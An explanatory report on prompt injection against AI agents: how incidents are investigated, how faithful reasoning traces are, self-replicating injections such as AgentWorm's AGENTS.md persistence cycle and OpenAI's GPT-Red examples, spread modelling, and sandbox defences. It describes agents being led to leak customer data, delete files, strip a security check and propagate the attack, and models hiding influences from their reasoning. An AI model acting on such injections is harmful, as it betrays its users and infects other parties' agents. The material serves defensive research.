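Whether a deletion is permanent depends on the backups and who can delete them. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups systematically attacked backup systems in 2025 and deleted backup copies from cloud storage. An agent with permission to delete both a file and its backup can do the same, so a company that relies on backups has to keep them where the agent can't delete them.

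*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is reversible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and prohibiting some. Under such a rule, the mail assistant could read, search and write drafts at full speed and ask only before sending. But a sales office may send hundreds of messages a day, and approving each one would bring back the fatigue. The company could instead require approval only for messages that contain data about someone other than the recipient. Normal replies to customers rarely need such data, so there would be few enough prompts for an employee to read each one properly.

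## What record an attack on an agent leaves

If the customer table reaches an outsider anyway, the company has to find out how. Dykstra observes in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) that incident response assumes investigators can reconstruct a system's behaviour well enough to explain what happened, limit the damage and prevent a repeat. They can usually do this for the search form, but whether they can for the mail assistant depends on what the company chose to record.

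### Reconstructing the attack on the search form

Investigators can work backwards from the loss:

1. The database's query log shows a search that returned 10,000 customers instead of a handful. It also contains the command itself, including a condition that no programmer wrote.
2. The web server's log shows which account sent a request at that moment, and from which network address.
3. The attacker probably needed several attempts, and a misplaced quotation mark makes the database report an error. The application may then record a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the error occurred. It leads to the line of code that built the command.
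4. The investigators type the same fragment into a copy of the system and get the whole table every time. They switch to a prepared statement, try again and get nothing, which confirms the cause.

In practice, investigators often have less evidence, because many companies don't log every database query and a web server's standard log usually leaves out text submitted through a form. But once investigators have the fragment, the code fully determines what the fragment does.

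### What the hijacked assistant leaves

| Record | Attack on the search form | Attack on the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | A fragment of SQL | An ordinary request to deal with the mail |
| Account | The login the attacker used | The employee's or the assistant's |
| Database query | Contains a foreign condition | A normal customer lookup |
| Errors | Stack traces from failed attempts | Possibly none |
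| Way out | An unusually large results page | A message from a valid sender |

A passage in one of the morning's emails caused the second attack, but a list of tool calls doesn't show that. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that such a log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent mail, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's reasoning. The assistant's answer to the employee may not help either, because an injection can make the agent omit the harmful action, as many did in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied.

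*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation of GPT-Researcher, a program that uses a language model to research questions and write reports, after it produced a report with false information. The program's log listed the research plan and the web pages it had opened. From these, the analyst could rule out manipulated pages and an invention by the model, which left a poisoned file in the user's document collection as the remaining explanation. But the log didn't show which files the program had loaded.

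The analyst then found 1,895 function calls in the source code that could have brought in outside data. Using the log, the analyst could rule out only 377 of them, and checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours. If the program had also logged each file's name before loading it, the analyst could have identified the poisoned document. Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the right function call in all eight of their test incidents, but it covers only programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. It doesn't cover the mail assistant, which chooses the order itself.

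### Replaying the same input

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how often a replay gives the same result. They restored simulated banking, chat, office and travel tasks to the exact moment the agent read an injection, with an identical context, and let the agent continue each task several times.

For most models that acted without first writing out their reasoning, two runs agreed 90% to 99% of the time on whether the agent followed the injection. With reasoning switched on, agreement fell to between 65% and 94%. Two coin tosses agree half the time, so at the lower end a single replay is weak evidence of what happened in the original run. These were mostly small models, and the figures varied a lot between them.

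Real cases are harder because investigators rarely have the identical context. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. They saved an image of the computer's disk after each action and compared successive images. The same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of notes. They attribute this to randomness in the model's output, small differences in the context, and outside services that respond differently each time. The configuration files and folder structure stayed the same across runs.

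In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to confirm the source of an unauthorised action by removing the suspicious text. The action didn't recur in two runs without the text, but it didn't recur in two unchanged runs either, so the test couldn't show whether the text was the source.

Some traditional faults are also hard to reproduce, such as those that occur when two processes change the same record at almost the same time. With an agent, investigators can still measure how often the attack works by replaying it. If it succeeds 30% of the time, nine exact replays give them a 96% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it succeeds 1% of the time, they need 299 replays for a 95% chance. This is practical, but only if they have the original context and the provider still offers the same version of the model.

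### Actions under a borrowed identity

OWASP's risk list for agents warns that many agents inherit the credentials of people or other systems, which creates what TechRepublic calls "attribution gaps". If the mail assistant uses the employee's account, the mail server records that the employee sent the customer table. If all the sales staff share one assistant account, the record doesn't show whose request the assistant was working on.

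Labels in the agent's own records can also be misleading. When OpenClaw delegates part of a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as a user message, although the main agent wrote it. Gruber and Hilgert could correct this using session identifiers that linked the helper to the main agent.

Traditional applications have the same problem. The search form uses one database account for all employees, so investigators can't identify the attacker from the database log alone and have to match it with the web server's log. The remedy is also similar. The company can give the assistant its own account and record which employee each action was for.

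But accurate identities in a log don't establish who wrote the instruction that led the assistant to send the records. The employee did ask the assistant to deal with the mail, so the log shows the same employee, assistant and permitted action whether the employee or an outsider wanted the records sent. Logs complete enough to identify the attacker in the search-form case therefore aren't enough to show whether the assistant was hijacked. Investigators also need a record of what the model read.

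### Context that no longer exists

OpenClaw doesn't store the complete context it sends to the model, so Gruber and Hilgert had to approximate it from conversation transcripts, memory files and settings, any of which may have changed since the incident. When a conversation gets long, OpenClaw replaces part of the history with a summary, and the transcript marks where this happened. The transcript also contains any changes the agent made to memory files, but not edits the user made directly.

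OpenClaw also deletes its daily logs after 24 hours, but intruders often go unnoticed for days or weeks. The transcripts last longer and are more informative. They contain each tool call with its arguments and result, and when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the file. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript can reveal that somebody has tampered with the transcript.

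An investigator needs the links between an agent's records as well as their text. Yun and colleagues took 64 cases from simulated banking tasks in which agents had cited the inputs behind their actions, using labels such as "in-3". They gave the logs to two language models and asked which record each citation referred to. In 28 cases, nobody could establish this without a table matching labels to records. Without the table, one of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, still named a record in 26 of the 28. It was right in 22 of them, but these were guesses, which an investigator couldn't defend as evidence. With the table, both models gave more answers that the records supported.

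### What a reasoning trace reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator might read that reasoning to learn why the assistant sent the table. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that reasoning traces are increasingly used as audit logs, and warns that such audits are unsound if the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

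Investigators often don't have the full text of the model's reasoning. OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider returns, which for Claude and Gemini models is a summary and an encrypted version of the original. Gruber and Hilgert still found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful.

A model's reasoning is faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

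*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The measurement is imprecise, since three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

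Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words that acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, points out that the overall rates were measured with a different method from this keyword search, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Still, the gap between reasoning and answers suggests that an investigator who has only the final answers will miss much of what the reasoning would reveal.

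These rates come from hints in exam questions rather than instructions in emails, so they don't show how often a hijacked agent's trace names the injection. In examples from agents, some traces mention the injected step and others don't. Jia and colleagues describe a run in which the first half of the reasoning was about finding a bill and never mentioned the injection or a password. The agent then followed the injection and changed the account password, and did so again in all four continuations from the same point. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a web agent that followed an injection without writing any reasoning, and another that explained the injected step as part of its task.

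But in the banking tasks where reruns gave different results, most of the runs that followed the injection did discuss it, usually early on. Nearly half of those that resisted also discussed it, so a mention shows that the model processed the passage, but not that it obeyed. Jia and colleagues also found that the reasoning affects the outcome. When they kept the first 30% of a run's reasoning and let the model continue from there, the new run ended the same way as the original in 73% of cases. When they kept 70%, this rose to 84%. A trace is therefore a good way to find a suspicious email, but it can't prove that the email was the cause, and an email it doesn't mention could still be the cause.

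### Injections that imitate the agent's own notes

GPT-Red found a class of injection that makes the trace even weaker evidence. The attacker plants text in, for example, a search result, and writes it to resemble the notes a model makes while reasoning. In an example from OpenAI, the model later referred to the planted text as its own earlier reasoning and sent out simulated private data. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied the same class of attack and found that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its label.

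The mail assistant's trace may contain a mistaken argument for sending the customer table to an outsider. If the argument first appeared in an incoming email, the outsider wrote it and the model only repeated it, but an investigator would normally conclude that the model made an error and that no attacker was involved.

An investigator can't distinguish these two cases from the trace alone, but can by checking the stored email, which contains the same argument with an earlier date and an outside sender. A provider's summary makes the comparison harder because it may reword the passage. OpenAI's newer models resist this class of attack much better than GPT-5.1 did, but an investigator can't assume a particular agent runs on one.

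### Traditional attacks that also blur the record

Intruders in conventional networks often avoid malware and instead use administrators' everyday remote-access and scripting tools. Security specialists call this living off the land. The logs then show a valid account running permitted commands, as they do for the hijacked assistant. Investigators can look for a login from an unfamiliar device or ask the account's owner about the activity. These checks help less with the assistant, which runs on its usual machine at the owner's request.

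An intruder may also destroy the evidence. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker broke into a web server, hid malicious code inside a normal Windows process and erased the security log. The investigation began with one clue from each end of the attack, and the erased log had contained the link between them. Conventional reconstruction tools stopped at the gap, while a general-purpose AI agent filled it with a step the operating system doesn't allow. HunterAgent, a tool built for such gaps, proposed an intermediate step and found support for it in a record that survived elsewhere on the system. An attacker who can only email the mail assistant can't erase the company's logs unless one of the assistant's tools can.

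Compiled programs don't record reasons for their actions, but investigators can work out why a program acted by following its logic from input to output. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model. Even a reasoning trace that misrepresents why the model acted gives investigators more than a database server does, as long as they treat it as a claim to verify.

Evidence also suggests that full logs make attacks on agents easy to trace. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a suspicious tool call and uses the reasoning records to link each call to the information behind it. It then compares the calls with what the user asked for and traces the unauthorised ones to their source. The researchers mixed logs of successful injections with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94% of 600 test attacks, the system found the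 exact log line where the injection entered. In a smaller comparison, OpenAI's Codex found it in 70% of cases without a special tracing method.

The reasoning records contributed a lot to this result. When the researchers linked tool calls only by their order in time, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another set of 100 attacks. The test also favoured AgentTracer, which was given the tool call to start from and logs that the attackers couldn't alter. Even so, few investigations of traditional attacks start with a record that contains the attacker's instructions in plain language.

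### Records that would settle the cause

David C advises companies to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. To establish the cause of an incident afterwards, a company needs:

- the complete context at each step, with the source of every item and a lasting link to the original email, file or web page
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
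- the agent's identity, the person it was working for, and whether a request, a schedule or another agent started the task
- the exact model version and settings, and the memory, skills and tool descriptions as they were at the time.

The agent must not be able to change any of these records.

Storage is manageable. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context, saving the whole context at every step takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, or about 10 megabytes of text. Saving only what each step added takes 100,000 tokens, about 0.4 megabytes, and investigators can still rebuild every step if the log also preserves any summaries that replaced earlier text. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the log would contain customers' mail and records and would itself be worth stealing. Cai and colleagues note that companies sometimes disable full logging because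 of storage and privacy concerns.

With these records, the investigators can first search the context for the address that received the customer table. If it appears only in an outsider's email, the assistant almost certainly got it from there. They can then restore the context in a sandbox and run the step many times with and without that email. If the assistant sends the table in 30 of 100 runs with the email and in none of 100 without it, the email caused the leak. If it sends the table in only one run with the email and in none without it, the difference could be chance, and the investigators would have to rely on the email's content.

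## How attacks spread between connected agents

After investigators find the email that made the mail assistant leak the customer table, they may also need to check the mail the assistant sent. Some of the people it writes to have agents that read their mail for them. If the attacker's text made the assistant repeat the instruction in its replies, those agents could follow it and leak their own companies' data.

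An attack can pass between agents in three ways:

- Self-replication: a prompt injection makes an agent copy it into output that other agents may read, so every hijacked agent becomes a new source.
- Delegation: a hijacked agent hands a harmful instruction to another agent as part of a shared task. The instruction doesn't have to contain an order to copy itself.
- A common source: many agents load the same poisoned skill, document or shared memory. None of them passes anything to the others.

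If malicious text hijacks half of the agents that read it, a poisoned skill that 1,000 agents load will hijack about 500 of them. An injection that spreads through delegation can't hijack more agents than the task involves. At the same rate, if one hijacked agent sends a self-replicating injection to four others, and each newly hijacked agent does the same, the injection will hijack two more agents in the first round, four in the second and about 1,000 in the tenth, as long as it keeps reaching agents that haven't read it before.

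The cleanup differs too. Deleting the poisoned skill prevents new infections, and cancelling the task usually stops the delegation, but deleting the email that started a self-replicating attack doesn't remove the copies.

### The Morris worm and the Samy worm

Self-replicating attacks are much older than AI agents. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It got into machines through a buffer overflow, a debugging feature in widely used mail software, and weak passwords. It also exploited trust between machines, since administrators often let users of one machine log in to its neighbours without a password. A common estimate, which began as a guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet. It kept reinfecting the same machines until many could do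 little but run copies of it.

The Samy worm of October 2005 is closer to an attack on agents. Members of MySpace, then a leading social network, could format their profiles with their own code. Samy Kamkar got a script past the site's filter and into his profile. When a logged-in member viewed the profile, the member's browser ran the script, which sent Kamkar a friend request and copied itself into the member's profile. Within about 20 hours, more than a million people had sent him a request, and MySpace took the site offline.

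| | Morris worm | Samy worm | Self-replicating injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What copies itself | A program | A script in profile text | Instructions in ordinary language |
| Why it works on the next victim | Code flaws, weak passwords and trusted neighbours | A gap in one website's filter | The model treats it as part of its task |
| What a person has to do | Nothing | View a profile | Sometimes nothing, sometimes give the agent a task |
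| What removes the cause | Software fixes and better passwords | One repair by MySpace | No complete fix yet |

The Samy worm already spread through content that people read every day, and it used each victim's own access to copy itself. But all its victims depended on the same filter, so MySpace could stop the worm everywhere by repairing that filter. Slammer also relied on one flaw, which a patch removed. A self-replicating injection, however, could pass between agents that different companies built from different code.

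### Two demonstrations from 2024

Researchers demonstrated a self-replicating injection in March 2024 and named it Morris II. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as an exercise. The targets were email assistants that looked up older messages before writing a reply. If an assistant retrieved the malicious email, the injection made it copy the same text into its reply, which then entered the recipient's stored mail. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack affects an assistant only as long as its searches keep retrieving the malicious email.

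*Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, followed in October 2024. It described a self-replicating attack on teams of agents that delegate parts of a task to one another. The first agent read a malicious instruction in an outside document and copied it into its message to the next agent. Each agent did the same until the instruction reached one with the tools to do damage. An agent that could only read documents could therefore pass the attack to one that could run code.

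News reports also use "AI worm" for self-spreading programs that use AI to carry out attacks. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes an experimental program that spreads between devices and uses AI to make decisions that human hackers normally make. Morris II and Prompt Infection instead turn other people's agents into carriers.

### The AgentWorm cycle

Zhang and colleagues moved from purpose-built assistants to one that people use, OpenClaw, which Gruber and Hilgert also examined. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026 and connects to over 50 messaging services. The attacker in this study is an ordinary member of a group chat who can also run a website and publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill market, but has no access to the victims' files.

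The attack repeats three stages:

1. Persistence. An agent that is already infected asks another agent in the chat to add some steps to its AGENTS.md file and presents them as normal setup. If the target hesitates, the infected agent continues to argue. If the target agrees, it writes two things into the file: a harmful task to perform at the start of every session, and a rule to pass the whole text on.
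2. Execution. When the next session starts, OpenClaw loads AGENTS.md into the model's context as trusted instructions, and the agent performs the harmful task.
3. Propagation. Whenever the agent posts in a shared chat, the rule makes it pass on the attack, and the agents that read the message become the next targets.

The researchers tried three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting computing power, and fetching further orders from the attacker's website. They also compared three routes of infection, in which the infected agent sent a link to a web page with the instructions, recommended a poisoned skill, or put the full instructions in the chat.

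In one recorded example, an infected agent called Alice welcomes an agent called Bob and asks it to add the steps. In its reasoning, Bob treats this as a genuine setup request. Just under two minutes after Alice's message, Bob sends the same request to a newcomer. This is slower than the Slammer worm, but two minutes is still too short for most owners to notice and step in.

### What 2,250 trials found

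Zhang and colleagues tested three routes, three harmful tasks and five models, running each of the 45 combinations 50 times. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if all three stages worked: the instructions were in the target's AGENTS.md file, the harmful task left a trace on the disk after a restart, and the target included the attack in its answer to a harmless message.

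| Model | Web page | Skill | Text in chat | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall and in 82% of those that used a skill. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through web pages and chat but not those through skills, which succeeded in 90% of trials. Installing a skill means accepting instructions from someone else, so a model's distrust of strangers in a chat may not help. But the researchers list "pre-installed skill packages" among the scripted parts of the experiment, so the 82% may not fully reflect how hard it is to get an agent to install one.

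Retries raised some models' failure rates much more than others'. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in 54% of trials on the first attempt and in 78% within three attempts, while GLM-5's rate rose only from 48% to 56%. Someone attacking a single company might give up after a refusal, but infected agents can keep trying without the attacker.

An agent can also pass on the attack without doing the harmful task. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the instructions into its file in 65% of trials and passed on the attack in 55%, but it performed the task in only 48%, often because it recognised a dangerous command after restarting. Averaged over the five models, agents passed on the attack in 73% of trials, so the 63% success rate underestimates how readily it spreads.

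The infection also persisted through restarts. In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and no agent removed the instructions from its file.

### Why some chains faded

An attack that infects one agent may not spread further, so Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains, 30 for each route, and followed each chain for up to five hops between agents.

| Route | Average length of chain | Success per hop |
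|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Text in chat | 3.0 hops | 74% |

The experiment stopped at five hops, so most of the skill chains might have continued. An infected agent that spreads the attack through a web page or a skill passes on only an address or a name, and the next agent downloads the original text. When the agent instead puts the text in the chat, the model has to write it out again, and the wording gradually changes. An order from a "coordinator" became a suggestion from a peer, and precise directions became vague. This happened even though the infected agent asked each target to paste back its new settings and compared them word by word with the original.

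Minimax-M2.5, the default model for the experiments, passed on the chat version in 99% of single-agent trials. If the chains used the same model, this suggests that nearly all of the fall to 74% came from changes in wording along the way.

When an attack spreads through a single web page or skill, its text stays intact, but all the victims depend on that one source. Whoever runs the server or the market can delete it, just as MySpace could repair its filter. Text that agents copy from chat to chat can't be deleted in one place, but it loses some of its effect at each hop. An attack that copied itself exactly from chat to chat would avoid both problems.

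### The sandbox that stopped AgentWorm

OpenClaw comes with a sandbox that the owner has to switch on. AgentWorm never succeeded in 180 trials with the sandbox on, across four of the models. The agent's changes to AGENTS.md stayed inside the sandbox, which OpenClaw discarded at the end of the session.

Other measures worked less well. Restricting the commands an agent could run blocked every harmful task, but 70% of the agents still passed on the attack, down from 76%. Written warnings in the agent's instructions lowered the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 37% at best. The warning and the attacker's steps were in the same file, and the model treated them as equally authoritative and tended to follow whichever was more specific.

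Zhang and colleagues then collected OpenClaw settings files published on GitHub. Of 82 readable files, 36 were backups of settings somebody had used, and 14 came from active deployments. None of them had the sandbox switched on. In 29 of the backups, the owner had required a login to reach the agent, but this doesn't stop AgentWorm, because its messages arrive in a session that is already logged in.

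The sample is small, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Although none of the 36 backups had a sandbox, nearly 10% of similar users could still use one. But finding none would be surprising if most owners used one.

The researchers also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, which Nous Research developed separately from OpenClaw. Hermes scans skills during installation, and its scanner blocked the original harmful tasks every time. After the researchers rewrote the tasks, the scanner did not flag them, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw with the same model. AgentWorm's method of persuasion worked on both systems, whereas the Morris worm had to carry separately compiled code for each of the two kinds of machine it infected.

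### An attack that crosses between platforms

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) examines whether one attack can travel through several kinds of agent software without being adapted to each. Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks, whose names they are withholding while the developers prepare fixes. They wrote a program that traces how each framework handles stored files and finds those whose contents later return to the model's context. It found 31 places where an attacker's text could persist this way.

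The danger comes from a sequence of events:

1. The agent writes text from an attacker into a stored file.
2. The agent later reads that file back into its context.
3. The agent takes a harmful action while the text is in its context.

Conventional security rules mostly treat writing as the threat to a system's integrity and reading as a threat to secrecy. Zha and Wang argue that for agents, reading can be more dangerous than writing, because what an agent reads can change what it decides to do.

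Some agents run on a schedule and check a file of pending tasks, so they can act on malicious text in that file without a request from anyone. If the agent then posts an update to a shared channel, other agents read it, save parts of it and repeat the process. Zha and Wang report that attacks spread this way across three hops between different frameworks with no human action after the start, whereas the Samy worm needed a person to view a page.

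In the same study, an agent that could handle only files and messages delegated work to a more powerful agent that could run code. The second agent treated the request as a legitimate part of their joint work, so the malicious instruction did not have to spread any further to do damage. An agent that reads malicious text can therefore cause more damage than its own permissions allow if other agents trust its requests.

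Zha and Wang also addressed the loss of original wording that had weakened AgentWorm's chat chains. One model writes a malicious text, a second summarises and rewords it as an agent might, and a third judges whether the result would still work. The process repeats until the text survives rewording. Other researchers can't yet repeat the test, because Zha and Wang have withheld the texts and the instructions for the three models. If the method works widely, rewording will slow future attacks much less than it slowed AgentWorm.

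### OpenAI's finding

OpenAI came across self-replicating injections in June 2026, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It described them on 25 September in a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) explains that, in addition to GPT-Red's usual goals, OpenAI required the injection to make the target repeat it somewhere public. Most of the tests involved connected services such as email and calendars.

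In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contains a request to reply only in Spanish and to quote the entire message at the end. The assistant does both, so its reply contains the same request, and an agent that reads the reply may also comply.

Because the reply quotes the original in full, the wording doesn't change. Many email programs already add the earlier message to a reply, so the quotation might not look odd. Of the attacks described so far, this one comes closest to spreading exact copies without a central source that a defender could delete.

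*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes other examples that did more harm. In one, an agent followed a false system warning, deleted a folder of reports, and then copied the injection into a file. In another, an agent read a false note about its earlier work and removed a security check from the script that builds a program. In Slack, a trail of messages gradually led an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. Cross also reports that agents left copies in code comments.

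In the email and file tests, both the attacking model and its target were based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The target in the Slack test was GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best production model until GPT-5.6. Every action in these tests was simulated. Cross stresses that the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection and don't include a chain of agents. They are good evidence that a model can copy an attack while doing an ordinary task, but they don't show how far the attack would spread.

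OpenAI has made self-replication one of GPT-Red's training goals and expects its future models to resist self-replicating attacks better. Antipov (2026) reports in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* that OpenAI runs the experiments with attacking models on its most heavily protected research computers.

### When an infection grows

Epidemiologists predict whether a disease will spread by estimating how many people each patient infects. The same calculation works for agents:

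R = c × p

Here c is the average number of new agents that an infected agent reaches before somebody cleans it up, and p is the chance that each of them becomes infected and passes on the attack. The number of new infections grows from round to round if R is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if R is below 1.

At AgentWorm's overall success rate of 63%, R exceeds 1 if c is greater than 1/0.63, or about 1.6. The table below also gives p^5, the chance that an attack survives five hops along a chain in which each agent contacts just one other.

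| Value of p | Where it comes from | c needed for growth | Chain survives five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | AgentWorm, skills | 1.2 | 37% |
| 0.63 | AgentWorm, all trials | 1.6 | 10% |
| 0.40 | AgentWorm, Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.029 | GPT-6 Sol, indirect injections | 35 | About 1 in 50 million |

Zhang and colleagues measured higher success rates per hop: 22% for text in chat, 47% for web pages and 82% for skills. However, they may have counted a hop as successful even if the harmful task didn't run, and they probably used the most compliant of the five models for the chains. The rate for GPT-6 Sol comes from OpenAI's October test of injections in general. An injection that also has to copy itself would probably succeed less often.

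An attack that would probably die out along a single chain of agents can still spread widely if each infected agent reaches several others. If each transmission succeeds with probability p = 0.63, the attack has only a 10% chance of surviving five hops along a chain. But if each infected agent reaches five new ones, it infects an average of R = 3.15 of them, and the fifth round adds about 310 infections on average (3.15^5).

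Chance still matters at the start. Suppose each infected agent reaches exactly two new ones, so that R is 1.26. Each contact either resists, with probability 1 − p, or becomes infected and starts a line of its own. If q is the probability that such a line eventually dies out, then

q = (1 − p + pq)^2

At p = 0.63, q is about 0.34, so roughly a third of outbreaks that start from one agent die out on their own. If an attacker starts with ten unconnected agents, the chance that all ten outbreaks die out is about 1 in 40,000.

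Zhang and colleagues made a similar projection for 40,000 agents that each meet five others per round. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents each round, the infected share settles at about 95%, even with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. If owners clean up half each round, the share settles at 37% to 58%, depending on the model.

### Which assumptions fail

These projections assume that agents contact each other at random, but real contacts are much less even. Sales staff mostly write to the same customers, so a self-replicating injection would soon reach people who have already received it. Many recipients also have no agent. If the mail assistant writes to 20 new people before anyone notices the infection, and one in ten has an agent that reads the message, c is 2. The attack would still grow slowly if p were 0.63, but it would die out if p were 0.4.

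That share may rise quickly. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, an August 2026 forecast, Miessler suggests that an attacker could collect addresses for months and wait until most people have an AI reading their mail. This plan is speculative, but under the formula, waiting that long would raise c even if the attack did not improve.

An infection can also spread further the longer it lasts. If the injection affects only one reply, c is the number of agents that read that reply. If the injected text stays in the agent's instruction file, as AgentWorm's did, the agent can reach new contacts every day until its owner finds the text. At a cleanup rate of 5% per round, an infection lasts 20 rounds on average.

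Real groups also include people, who may ask why an English-speaking company has started to answer in Spanish, or why a colleague's assistant is trying to change another agent's settings. Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary messages from people and other agents to distract a target from the attack, and length limits on some platforms could cut off part of the attack message. They conclude that a real attack would spread more slowly than theirs and succeed less often at each hop.

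An average value of p can hide local outbreaks. Suppose an injection infects 90% of agents that run one model and none that run any other. If a tenth of all agents run that model, the average p is 0.09. With c at 5, R is 0.45, and the attack seems certain to die out. But inside a company where every agent runs the vulnerable model, R is 4.5. Figures for the whole population therefore overstate the protection of a company that uses one model throughout.

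The same is true across companies, because many developers build their agents on a few popular models. Mixing models helps only partly, because many of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected also worked on other companies' models.

### Shared skills and project files

A poisoned skill can compromise many agents without replicating. If 10,000 agents load it and it hijacks 82% of them, the attacker controls 8,200 agents. That rate comes from a small set of models and one kind of attack, so it isn't a forecast for real skills. ClawHub automatically scans new skills for malware, but Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't require anyone to review the code or check how a skill behaves.

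Public code can spread attacks in a similar way, because many coding agents may open the same project. Antipov mentions a test of 11 popular agents in which malicious instructions were placed in ordinary project files, such as the introduction or the build script. Ten agents were vulnerable in at least some scenarios. If an agent then copies the instructions into another project, as in OpenAI's tests with code comments, the attack also becomes self-replicating.

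Traditional software has this problem too, and on a larger scale than anyone has demonstrated for agents. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. It stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to add itself to their other packages. It spread without AI agents because developers' computers automatically run code from the packages they install. Skill markets add a route for attacks written in ordinary language, which scanners designed for malicious code may miss.

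### Cases outside the laboratory

No real-world case of a self-replicating prompt injection was known in late September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026). OpenAI also reported no sign of one outside its training and test environments. The AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer was a real attempt to hijack an agent, but Forever Security didn't report that the file copied itself.

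The lack of known cases is reassuring, but attackers may have had little reason to try while few people's agents read each other's messages. An attack could also be hard to notice. The Morris worm slowed machines until they were almost unusable, and the Samy worm gave its author a million friend requests, whereas an infected agent can spread an attack by adding some text to its messages while still doing its normal work.

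To confirm a case, investigators would have to show that an agent acted on text from a hijacked agent and then passed the text on. For an attack by email, they would need both the sending and the receiving company's records of what their agents read and sent. A company that finds only its own infected agent can't tell whether the text came directly from an attacker or from another victim.

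## Which established defences still work for agents

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm, although a sandbox doesn't make the model any harder to mislead. Engineers have used sandboxes to confine untrusted programs for decades, but prepared statements, another old defence, have no equivalent inside a language model. Whether an old defence still works is therefore a good test of how different attacks on agents are. In the part of security that a defence covers, the difference is one of degree if the defence gives the same guarantee for an agent as for an application, and one of kind if no version of it does.

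### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that established defences still apply to agents. An operating system doesn't trust the programs it runs. A program can ask to open any file, but the system checks each request against rules that the program can't change. The paper proposes the same arrangement for agents, in which the model may request any action and ordinary code outside the model decides whether to carry it out.

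Security engineers call the code that decides which requests to allow a reference monitor. Together with the rules, the sandbox and the operating system, it forms the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. The model is not part of this base, so an attacker who controls it completely can still do only what the rules permit. The same rules also stop harmful requests that the model makes by mistake.

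The researchers apply five principles. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had already described the first and third in 1975.

- Least privilege: a component gets only the permissions its task requires.
- Tamper resistance: untrusted components can't alter the trusted computing base.
- Complete mediation: the reference monitor checks every request, and there is no way around it.
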